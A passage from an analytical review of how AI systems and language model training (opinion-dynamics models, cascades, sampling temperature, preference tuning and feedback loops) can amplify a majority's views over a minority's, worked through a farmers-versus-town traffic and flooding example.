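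An AI with a retention of 0.98 updates very slowly. After 34 rounds of conversation, half of its answer would still come from what it was saying at the start. This does no harm in the model, where the truth never changes. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* shows that simple averaging has new problems when the truth changes. If a quarry opened in the valley and doubled the traffic, the AI's answer would stay close to the old figure for many rounds.

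### How much Theorem 2 depends on extreme cases

Acemoglu and colleagues note that their bounds on segregation are sufficient but not necessary, and that they chose them to simplify the analysis. Applying their formulas to narrower ranges shows how much the result depends on how wide the range is.

| Segregation (h) | Reliance of each group | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 80 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Retention above about 0.98 |
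| 8 to 20 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Retention above about 0.91 |
| 2 to 5 | Anything from 0 to 1 | At a retention of 0.5, a weight between 0.703 and 0.747 |
| 8 to 80 | Between 0.1 and 0.5 | At a retention of 0.5, a weight between 0.803 and 0.847 |
| Any | Equal in both groups | Representative data, at any retention |

The second row confirms that a high threshold can appear when segregation is below 20k. But in the third row, a usable band exists at a retention of 0.5, where the theorem would rule one out within the range it covers. The band narrows as updating gets faster and is less than a point wide at a retention of 0.1.

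The fourth row keeps the extreme segregation and removes only the extreme patterns of reliance, in which one group ignores the AI or the other relies on it almost entirely. That alone restores a band of more than four points, even though groups can still differ fivefold in how much they rely on the AI.

Theorem 2 applies a very demanding standard. A training weight fails if it does slightly worse than no AI in a single society, however unlikely that society is and however much the weight helps in others. This standard is reasonable for a developer who knows nothing about its users. A developer who could measure reliance even roughly would have a much wider choice of weights, and would gain more from that measurement than from slowing its updates.

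### Local systems

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider replacing the single AI, which they call a global aggregator, with local ones that each specialise in a topic. These can include local newspapers and professional bodies as well as specialised AI models. Their model has two topics and two groups, and each group has first-hand information about only one topic. The local system for a topic trains only on the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the system more than the other group. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero.

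Suppose the farmers know that the road floods 10 days a year, and the townspeople know how long people wait at the clinic in town. The efficient benchmark gives each group all the weight on its own topic. In the table, h is 5 and retention is 0.5. With local systems, each group's reliance is 0.3 on its own system and 0.1 on the other group's. With a single AI trained on representative data, each group's reliance on it is 0.3.

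| Topic | Informed group | Its weight without AI | With local systems | With one AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Town | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.849 |
| Road | Farmers | 0.097 | 0.402 | 0.151 |

Without AI, the district comes to believe that the road floods on about one day a year. With one AI its estimate is 1.5 days, and with local systems it is 4 days. Local systems improve learning here compared with no AI, as they do on every topic under Proposition 4, but the district's estimate is still less than half the actual number of flood days.

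By Theorem 3, a single AI must do worse than the local systems on at least one topic. The single AI uses the same training weight for both topics, so if the town has a weight of 0.849 on the clinic, it also has 0.849 on the road, which leaves the farmers 0.151. The town's weight on the clinic is then 0.151 below the benchmark, and the farmers' weight on the road is 0.849 below it. These shortfalls add up to 1, as they do for any other training weight and without AI. Local systems reduce both shortfalls, so their total is below 1, in this case 0.648. A single AI therefore cannot match them on both topics, though it can do better on one. With 30% of its data from the town, it would give the farmers a weight of 0.412 on the road, slightly more than the local system does, but the town's weight on the clinic would drop to 0.588.

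### What the local result assumes

Proposition 4 holds even without the assumption that each group relies more on its own system. In proving Proposition B.1, Acemoglu and colleagues show that the training weight at which amplification begins is always strictly between 0 and 1, however much each group relies on each system. A system that learns only from farmers has a training weight of 0, so it always raises the farmers' influence, and one that learns only from the town always raises the town's.

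The farmers' knowledge spreads best when outsiders also use their system, which does little for everyone else if only the farmers trust it. When the farmers' reliance on it is 0.3, the district believes in 1.8 days of flooding if the townspeople ignore the system, 4 days if their reliance is 0.1, and 5.7 days if it is 0.3.

The results depend much more on each topic having a single informed group. If everyone in the district had equally good information about the road, the benchmark would give the farmers a weight of 0.2. The farmers' system would give them 0.402, increasing the error from 10 points to 20. A system that learned only from the town would also increase the error, by raising the town's weight from 0.903 to 0.950 when it should be 0.8.

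The farmers' system is better than no AI as long as the farmers deserve more than about 25% of the weight, which they would if one farmer's observation were worth 1.33 townspeople's. The town's system is better than no AI only if the town deserves more than about 93%, which would require one townsperson's observation to be worth more than three farmers'. Conversation already gives the town so much influence that it should get more only if it has nearly all the information. The argument for local systems therefore applies mostly to systems that learn from minorities.

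The starting belief of zero matters just as much. A townsperson who has never thought about flooding is treated as sure there is none, so the farmers' estimate gets averaged with 800 zeros. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends the DeGroot model to people who have no opinion until somebody passes one on to them. If the townspeople were like this, every opinion about the road would trace back to a farmer, and the farmers would have all the weight whether there was no AI, a single AI or local systems. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar assumption about the AI, which starts with no opinion of its own, but not about the people.

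Which version is more realistic depends on the topic. People often have no view on an obscure technical question. But sometimes uninformed people do have an opinion and share it, like the townspeople who believe the road is safe because they have driven it on dry weekends.

Theorem 3's comparison is also narrower than its wording suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues specify that the single AI gives a separate answer on each topic but applies the same training weights to every topic. A single AI that learned about the road from farmers and about the clinic from townspeople would match the local systems exactly, provided people relied on it in the same way. The harm comes from the uniform weighting, which a developer could in principle avoid within one model.

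Using several models may have a different benefit. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. They trained each copy on its share, pooled and shuffled what the copies wrote, and trained them again on that output, repeating the process for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted unseen genuine text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. Several models still did better than one when 10% of the data in each round was original text.

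The researchers attribute this to models correcting each other's errors, which is different from giving an informed minority more weight. They divided the text at random, so no model specialised in what a particular group knew. They also pooled the models' outputs in every round, whereas local systems keep each topic's training data separate.

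## Theory: models in which people keep disagreeing, follow the crowd or get personal answers

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone in the district ends up with the same estimate, nobody looks at the road again, and the AI gives all its users the same answer. Other models drop these assumptions, and in several of them the farmers keep disagreeing with the town indefinitely. Their disagreement gives them only limited protection, because an AI can still raise the town's weight in the district's average opinion.

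### People who return to their first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed one thing in DeGroot's model in 1990. As the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, each person also has a fixed, private innate opinion, which counts again in every round:

new belief = σ × (innate opinion) + (1 − σ) × (average belief of contacts)

The stubbornness σ is the weight people give their innate opinion. At zero this is DeGroot's model, and at 1 nobody listens to anyone.

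If everyone in the district has a stubbornness of 0.3, the traffic estimates settle at 495 in town and 448 on the farms, so nearly half of the original disagreement remains. Because there is no consensus, the town's influence here means its weight in the district's average belief. That weight is 0.855, compared with 0.903 when nobody is stubborn.

This model can easily include the AI of Acemoglu and colleagues, although their paper does not combine the two. Suppose people listen to others as before, but 30% of what they hear comes from the AI. The table shows the town's weight in the average belief when h = 5. Retention is 0.5 in the first row and makes no difference in the others, because people keep bringing their innate opinions back into the conversation and the AI's first answer eventually stops mattering.

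| Stubbornness (σ) | No AI | 80% of data from the town | 95% | Amplification begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.903 | 0.849 | 0.928 | 0.903 |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.864 |

Stubbornness shrinks the AI's effect, whether it amplifies or reduces the majority's influence. It also lowers the training weight at which the AI starts to amplify the majority, relative to the same society without AI. Stubborn farmers lose less influence in conversation, so the AI has less to correct. An AI with 89% of its data from the town would reduce the town's influence in a district of easily persuaded people and increase it in a stubborn one.

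When stubbornness is 0.3 and 95% of the data comes from the town, the groups still end up 40 vehicles apart, and the town's weight still rises by two points.

### Accurate predictions that wear disagreement down

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, give each person a different answer. Their AI is a platform that predicts every user's opinion and shows content to match. The prediction shifts the opinion with which a person enters the next period of conversation:

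starting opinion = (1 − β) × (innate opinion) + β × (prediction for that person)

People then talk as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with each person's starting opinion in place of the innate one. The platform retrains on the opinions they express and predicts again.

Suppose the platform predicts that each person will repeat the opinion they last expressed. Wu and colleagues prove that, under natural assumptions about the network, opinions become less varied as people rely more on these predictions, and approach consensus as that reliance approaches 1. This happens even though the predictions are perfectly accurate at equilibrium and don't directly push anyone towards someone else's view. The opinion a farmer last expressed was already partly shaped by townspeople. When the platform shows the farmer that opinion again, it partly replaces the innate opinion that kept the farmer distinct.

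The table applies their rule to the district, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and enough conversation between updates for beliefs to settle.

| Reliance on predictions (β) | Town's estimate | Farmers' estimate | Town's weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 448 | 0.855 |
| 0.3 | 494 | 456 | 0.864 |
| 0.9 | 491 | 483 | 0.895 |
| Approaching 1 | 490 | 490 | 0.903 |

The AI lowers the farmers' weight by almost five points even though it overrepresents nobody. In this example, the farmers stop losing weight when the town's weight reaches 0.903, which is its value when nobody is stubborn.

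The platform may also extrapolate from people it observes to people it does not. Wu and colleagues prove that the whole population can then approach consensus even if information flows only within the observed group. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), where some of the researchers work, describes this as an implicit link between people who have never spoken. For example, farmers who never post could come to agree with townspeople they have never met.

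### AI that rewrites what people tell each other

An AI can also alter messages between people, for example when a social network offers to improve a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or polish posts on 13 contested topics and told them to keep the writer's meaning. The models still shifted opinions in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism.

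The researchers then put such an AI into the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the AI moves each message a fraction e of the way towards a neutral point n:

opinion others perceive = (1 − e) × (opinion held) + e × n

If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion shifts by

shift = (1 − σ) / (σ + (1 − σ)e) × (one-off bias)

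where the one-off bias is e times the distance from the average innate opinion to n. Suppose average support for raising the road is 0.4, n is 0.7 and e is 0.1. Editing everyone's innate opinion once would add 0.03. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift is 0.057, and with a stubbornness of 0.1 it is 0.142. As stubbornness approaches zero, the whole population moves to 0.7, whatever anyone believed at first.

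Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured in one model, Gemma 3. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The effect was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side.

So this kind of AI can help a minority as easily as a majority, and a company can choose which it helps. The researchers tested the instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok, the model behind the feature, supported the pro-life posts more often. They traced the difference to one guideline, which invites Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

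Simulated conversations between language models also suggest that stubbornness limits this kind of distortion. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the bias in the models' wording compounded until populations that followed DeGroot's rule reached a confident but wrong consensus. Populations anchored to their initial opinions moved much less.

### Following the crowd

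The models so far treat opinions as numbers that people average. In an information cascade, people see what others did but not why. For example, visitors arrive one at a time and choose between the valley road and a detour. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and follows it whenever the other evidence is balanced. If the first two take the road, the third can infer that both had evidence for it, so the road is the right choice with a probability of 84.5%. If the third visitor's own evidence favors the detour, that probability falls only to 70%, so they take the road anyway. From then on, nobody's choice reveals anything new. The crowd settles on the wrong choice 15.5% of the time.

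In *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026), some visitors consult an AI instead of gathering evidence. The AI gives them all the same answer, which never changes. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Visitors know how common AI users are but not which visitors used the AI, so ten identical choices might reflect ten observations or one AI answer repeated.

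If the AI is less accurate than private evidence, its users follow the crowd, and its answer never becomes public. When more than half of the visitors use it, wrong cascades are more likely than without AI. When fewer do, the result depends on how people break ties. A small share of AI users can make wrong cascades less likely, because others discount a run of identical choices and keep using their own evidence for longer.

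An AI that is right more than 84.5% of the time determines the outcome by itself. People can eventually infer its answer from its users' choices, and the crowd follows it. The crowd is then wrong exactly as often as the AI, no matter how many people use it or how good their own evidence is.

Between these cases, a better AI can make the crowd less accurate. In Wang's example, 10% of people use the AI, and the crowd's error rate jumps twice as the AI improves. The larger jump comes when the AI's accuracy reaches 84.5%. Just below that level, the crowd is wrong about 11.7% of the time, because people with contrary evidence can still overturn the AI's answer. Just above it, they no longer try, and the crowd is wrong 15.5% of the time, as often as with no AI. The AI has to reach about 88.3% accuracy before the crowd is as accurate as it was just before the jump.

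Wang's model has no majority or minority group, but a farmer who has seen the flood corresponds to a person with contrary evidence. If the AI had learned from townspeople that the road is safe, the farmer's evidence would disappear from public view once the crowd followed the AI. The model may understate this danger because its visitors know exactly how accurate the AI is and how widely people use it.

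### An AI that leaves out the edges

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models another failure, in which the AI reports only the middle of what there is to know. The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution with long tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, take a cheaper AI sample from the middle, or do neither. The AI's samples never fall more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, a range that would cover only the central 55% of a normal distribution. Public knowledge is an estimate built from the latest 100 samples.

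People earn more when their samples bring public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out what the AI omits. They learn what each source is worth from the previous round:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observed value − old estimate)

Here η is the speed of learning. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would move estimates away from the evidence.)

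Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full samples, 0.22 when they cost 20% less and 0.40 when they cost half as much. Faster learning reduces the harm, and an AI does little harm if it cuts off only what lies more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Progressive collapse also requires generational turnover, in which newcomers assume existing public knowledge covers the full range and the AI narrows it again. Without turnover, the public loses some of the tails only once.

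Peterson's model is about unusual knowledge rather than small groups, but a small group's knowledge can be unusual. Suppose 80% of a society are townspeople who all estimate 500 vehicles, and 20% are farmers who all estimate 400. The mean is 480 and the standard deviation is 40, so the townspeople's estimate is half a standard deviation from the mean and the farmers' is two standard deviations from it. An AI that cut off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean would always report the townspeople's estimate, although only 80% of people hold it.

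Knowledge can also shrink because people stop producing it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who study their own situation add a little to what the community knows, and AI advice replaces that effort. According to the summary in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can make society better off, but very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a threshold, after which it keeps falling. The model does not distinguish between groups. In the district, though, few people watch the road in the rain, and the AI would have nobody to learn from if they stopped.

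### Personal answers and separate models

Personalised AI might protect a minority by learning from each user separately. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse this for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style and in every round moves part of the way towards a target:

target = (1 − c) × (preferred style) + c × (AI's style)

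The AI retrains on a weighted average of what everyone writes. If all writers have the same conformity, c, the difference between any two of them shrinks to (1 − c) times the difference in their preferred styles. If each writer has a personal AI that takes a fraction p of each update from its own user and the rest from everyone, the difference shrinks less, to (1 − c)/(1 − pc) times the difference in preferred styles.

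Suppose farmers and townspeople prefer different words for the same things, conformity is 0.6, and 95% of the training weight goes to the town. With one shared AI, farmers end up using the town's words 57% of the time, and those words make up 89% of usage across the district. With personal AIs that take two thirds of each update from their own user, farmers use the town's words 32% of the time, and the district-wide share is 85%. That share returns to 80% only with full personalisation.

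In simulations with 100 writers, the researchers' measure of diversity rose from 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation. The researchers also show that writers who choose how much to conform may conform too much, because they ignore how others benefit from their distinctive style.

The model covers style, and the researchers do not claim that beliefs behave the same way. A personal AI that learned from a farmer would preserve the farmer's view of the road, but the townspeople would learn nothing from that AI.

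Separate AI products could have a similar effect. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiral in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from its users' feedback, and the difference attracts more like-minded users. The researchers trained copies of a small model on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies then chose different answers to 31.9% of new survey questions, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. The researchers ran each condition only once.

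Pooling feedback therefore keeps the models from drifting apart, but it makes them something like the single aggregator of Acemoglu and colleagues again, in which the minority has only its share of the training weight.

A personal answer does not have to agree with its user. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the AI adviser. The adviser agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and in some runs it received the user's profile or previous answer. The researchers compared these groups' average ratings after seven rounds, on a five-point scale, with those of groups that had no AI.

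In mixed groups, a neutral adviser without personal information changed the average rating by 0.069 points. An adviser told to disagree changed it by 0.123, or by 0.211 when it had the user's profile. A profile also made an agreeing adviser more influential. In like-minded groups, the neutral adviser changed the average rating by 0.123, apparently because it interrupted members who were reinforcing each other's views.

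These results are weak evidence about majorities. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so a shift towards the minority counts the same as one away from it. The results for which statements moved opinion were also only loosely correlated across the three language models, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4.

### What decides between dominance and division

| Model | Long-run outcome | What a minority's influence depends on |
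|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Consensus | Training weights, segregation and reliance |
| Wu and colleagues | Division that fades as reliance grows | How far predictions replace innate opinions |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Division around a shifted average | Which side the AI's neutral point favors |
| Wang | Everyone makes the same choice | Whether the AI's answer matches the minority's evidence |
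| Peterson | Knowledge narrows towards the center | Distance from the center and the price of other sources |
| Thejaswi and colleagues | Lasting differences in style | Training weights, conformity and personalisation |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Models drift apart | Whether developers pool feedback |
| Grisold and Schneider | Small shifts after seven rounds | Unknown, since the measure has no direction |

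Peterson's model comes closest to predicting that a majority takes over completely, provided the majority's view is near the center. Wu and colleagues' model predicts a smaller gain for the majority in a segregated society, even without skewed data. In the models of Wang and of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI's own position prevails or gains support, which helps the majority only if the AI has adopted the majority's view.

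Whether division lasts depends on whether the minority's original view keeps influencing later opinions. It does so through innate opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and through preferred styles in the model of Thejaswi and colleagues. In DeGroot's model, initial beliefs enter only once, and in a cascade, private evidence stops becoming public. Heavy reliance on predictions has a similar effect on stubborn people, because it replaces their innate opinions with ones that conversation has already changed.

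Which group gains depends on what the AI's answers contain compared with what people would otherwise have heard. So even if surveys found the farmers still disagreeing after years of AI use, the AI could still have reduced their influence.

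## Training experiments: how a majority in the data becomes a larger majority in the output

The aggregator of Acemoglu and colleagues outputs the average of what it has learned, but a language model's answers can differ from that average. Developers train the model in stages that reward different things, then choose how it turns probabilities into answers. If 85% of the text about the valley road comes from the town, the town's view could make up 85% of the answers, nearly all of them, or even a minority.

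### Prediction training rewards the proportions in the data

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60 of 100 otherwise identical passages continue with "safe" and 40 with "flooded". If the model gives "safe" a probability of q, its average penalty is

penalty = −0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

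If 60 of every 100 passages state the majority view and a model gives that view probability q, its average penalty (log loss) is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. The penalty is lowest when q equals the majority's share of the data, so pretraining favors calibrated output. An overconfident model is penalized heavily on the 40 passages that contradict the majority view.

Small experiments come close to this ideal when two answers compete. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four language models fine-tuned on data with two conflicting answers to the same questions. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split theirs just as evenly.

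The closest experiment to one that varies a viewpoint's share of the data uses mathematics instead of opinions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only reproduced frequencies would assign half of the probability to the correct solution. When all the errors followed the same false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Across the four model sizes, about half of this shortfall disappeared when the two solutions were equally long, since longer strings are less probable.

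When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but had no advantage in smaller models. Training therefore filtered out some of the random errors but not the consistent ones. A mistake that all the townspeople make for the same reason resembles the consistent errors, so prediction training alone offers little protection against it.

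Krestnikov also compared the two solutions in forced choices, which count how often the model assigns one a higher probability than the other. The model that gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability ranked them higher in 87.4% of these comparisons. A forced choice does not show how the probability is divided. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and ten different errors have 0.05 each, the correct answer wins every comparison with only half of the total probability.

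Krestnikov's test with unequal shares also used forced choices. Models chose a consistent false rule 72% of the time when it supplied 60% of the data, and 90% of the time when it supplied 80%. These figures measure how often the majority answer ranks first, and its share of sampled answers could be much lower. They don't establish amplification, because a perfectly calibrated model that had learned a 60/40 split for every problem would choose the majority answer every time.

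### Choosing the answer

A system that always gives its likeliest answer turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. A system that samples draws answers at random according to their probabilities, and developers can adjust the draw with a setting known as temperature. At temperature T, with two possible answers and a probability p for the majority's, the majority's share of the output is

share = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

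A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Squaring turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, so after rescaling the majority's share rises from 60% to 69%.

| Majority's share of the data | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Likeliest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
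| 85% | 85% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 100% |

In the district, an AI that both groups rely on equally amplifies the town's influence if more than 90.3% of what it passes on comes from the town. An AI trained on 85% town text stays below that threshold at a temperature of 1 but exceeds it at temperatures below about 0.78, even though the training data and the people are the same.

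The calculation is exact for one-word answers. In longer answers, temperature applies at every word, and the output depends on the wording as well as the view. Suppose 60 of 100 passages warn drivers about the road, 20 in each of three phrasings, while the other 40 all say "it is safe". The most likely phrase is then "it is safe", which is the minority view. Picking the most likely answer favors the largest group that uses the same wording, which is usually but not always the majority.

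Telling a model to answer in the right proportions may not restore them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether models can choose between two actions with stated probabilities. When the instructions called for one action 1% of the time, Nemotron, an open-weight model, chose it in 56% of its immediate answers. Reasoning before answering made choices more deterministic. A higher temperature made one model's answers less extreme, but at every temperature tested, each open-weight model missed at least five of the nine target probabilities by a statistically significant margin. Giving the models an external source of random numbers helped.

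Developers can also discard minority answers before training by keeping only the most common answer to each question. *Learning to vary* (2025) compares this with fine-tuning on several people's answers, using sentences that people had continued in different ways. Fine-tuning on several continuations of each sentence brought GPT-2 and Mistral-7B closer to the spread of human continuations. Fine-tuning on only the most common continuation helped mainly where people hardly disagreed.

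### How preference tuning changes the shares

In preference tuning, a reward model learns from raters' comparisons to give each answer a score, called a reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 60% of raters prefer "safe" to "flooded", the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

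The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. With λ for the strength of the penalty for moving away, the goal is to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two answers is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), where p is the first answer's probability before tuning and q its probability afterwards. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

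ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (difference in reward)/λ

For any number of answers, the survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, gives the same solution in this form:

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

Since the exponential of the difference in reward is just the raters' odds, the two-answer case becomes

tuned odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/λ)

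Suppose the starting model is evenly split and 60% of raters prefer "safe". With λ = 1, the tuned model's odds of answering "safe" are 1.5, so it gives that answer 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and it answers "safe" 98% of the time. With no penalty, it always gives the preferred answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

| Town's share before tuning | Raters who prefer the town's view | After tuning, λ = 1 | After tuning, λ = 0.1 |
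|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 40% | 73% | 6% |
| 95% | 40% | 93% | 25% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that the penalty is usually weak, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that if a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and λ is 0.1, the answer that 80% of raters prefer ends up as 99.9999% of the output. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

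The last two rows of the table show that the majority among the raters can override the majority in the data. At λ = 0.1, the farmers' view would become the more common answer if 57.3% of raters preferred it, even though the farmers wrote only 5% of the text. Preference tuning therefore amplifies the town's view only if the raters side with the town or have almost no preference.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar reversal in models that learned mathematics from two collections of worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, one model wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of the first collection and 28% in the style of the second. During reinforcement learning, it converged on the second style within one pass through the training problems. When the researchers doubled the first collection's share of the pretraining data, the model converged on the first style instead and performed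 worse. Reinforcement learning pushed the model towards a single style in both cases, but the initial majority did not determine which one. In most runs, it was the style that had performed best after pretraining.

People also give a third kind of answer about the road, such as "it depends on the rain". Suppose a starting model gives this answer 5% of the time, "safe" 80% and "dangerous" 15%. If 60% of raters prefer "it depends" to "safe", and raters are evenly split between "safe" and "dangerous", tuning at λ = 0.05 raises "it depends" to more than 99%. The output becomes less varied, but it now includes what the farmers know. Narrowing the range of answers harms a minority only if the remaining answer leaves out the minority's view.

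Distortion also has sources other than tuning. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style in text from 13 models. On average, the phrase "delve into" appeared about 37 times as often as in human-written text, and semicolons appeared a thirtieth as often. A comparison of four models with and without instruction tuning found no statistically significant difference. Mahapatra mainly attributes the distortion to users' requests, which lead models to write formal, explanatory text. On this explanation, the models may match the proportions found in that kind of text but not those in the whole corpus.

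This is weak evidence that tuning does nothing, because in one of the four pairs the average feature went from 8 times its normal frequency before tuning to 105 times afterwards, and the test still found no significant difference. Mahapatra also generated the text at a temperature of 0.7, which favors common choices by itself. But the explanation would apply to viewpoints too. A question in the style of a travel guide may lead the model to repeat what travel guides say about the road, whatever the farmers have written elsewhere.

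### Preference collapse and an attempt to prevent it

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term "preference collapse" for tuning that virtually ignores minority preferences, and traces the problem to the starting model. Even at λ = 1, the tuned odds equal the raters' odds only if the starting model is evenly split. If the starting model and the raters both favor the town 80 to 20, tuning counts the same majority twice, and the town gets 94%. If the starting model gives the farmers' answer no probability at all, tuning can't restore it, whatever the raters prefer. A weak penalty is a separate cause of amplification, because it enlarges the raters' majority from any starting point.

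As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues proposed preference matching. It drops the penalty for leaving the starting model and adds a bonus for varied output, so the goal becomes

average reward + entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With two answers, the solution is ln(q/(1 − q)) = difference in reward, where q is the model's probability of giving the first answer. The model therefore gives each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it, and the starting model no longer matters.

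That independence is also a practical problem, because the starting model keeps the text readable. When the researchers applied the method to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity (how improbable text is, word by word) reached 2,344, compared with 7 after ordinary tuning. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers to which the starting model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

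They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, training on a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons. They measured the divergence between the model's preferences for pairs of answers and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. It fell by 29% for Llama, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68.

These numbers are less informative about minority views than the theory is. The OPT figures come from runs at λ = 0.1, and the researchers used the reward divided by λ as the target. A model could then score perfectly by giving an answer 98% of the time when only 60% of raters prefer it. The Llama figures come from runs at λ = 1, where the target is the raters' actual split. But in those runs, the model that matched the target better had lower entropy (0.79 compared with 1.05), so its output was less varied overall.

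The evidence that starting models are lopsided has a similar weakness. For random pairs of answers, Llama's starting probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length partly explains this. An answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a long answer is far less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses.

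Slocum and colleagues tested a rival remedy, Soft Preference Learning, which keeps the pull towards the starting model and adds a separate adjustable bonus for entropy. With τ for the strength of that bonus, the solution is

tuned odds = (starting odds)^(λ/τ) × (raters' odds)^(1/τ)

Ordinary tuning is the case where τ = λ. Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers and 60% of the raters favor the town. With λ = 0.1, ordinary tuning raises the town's share of answers to 99.6%, while setting τ = 1 lowers it to 63%.

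The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with ordinary tuning at higher temperatures, using Mistral-7B. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between diversity and quality in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. On two factual tests, the model's confidence became a poorer guide to its accuracy after ordinary tuning and a better one after Soft Preference Learning.

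However, quality fell as the bonus grew, so the method worked best somewhere between ordinary tuning and proportional output. Quality may have fallen partly because some disagreement is noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset, and if much of that is carelessness, strengthening the majority in the output gives better answers, as Condorcet's theorem would predict. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that preference tuning improves performance but can narrow the range of political views a model expresses.

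Both remedies try to match the raters' preferences. If every rater lived in the town, even a perfect match would reproduce only the town's opinions.

### Data feedback loops

The training data so far has come from people, but in a data feedback loop, some of it comes from earlier versions of the model. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a loop in which each round adds new examples, some labeled by people and the rest by the latest model. The developer then retrains the model on all the examples collected to date.

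They proved a limit on how far this can push the output away from the original human data. Let δ be the most that training can add to the bias in one round, and f the fraction of new examples with human labels. Then

maximum change in bias = δ / f

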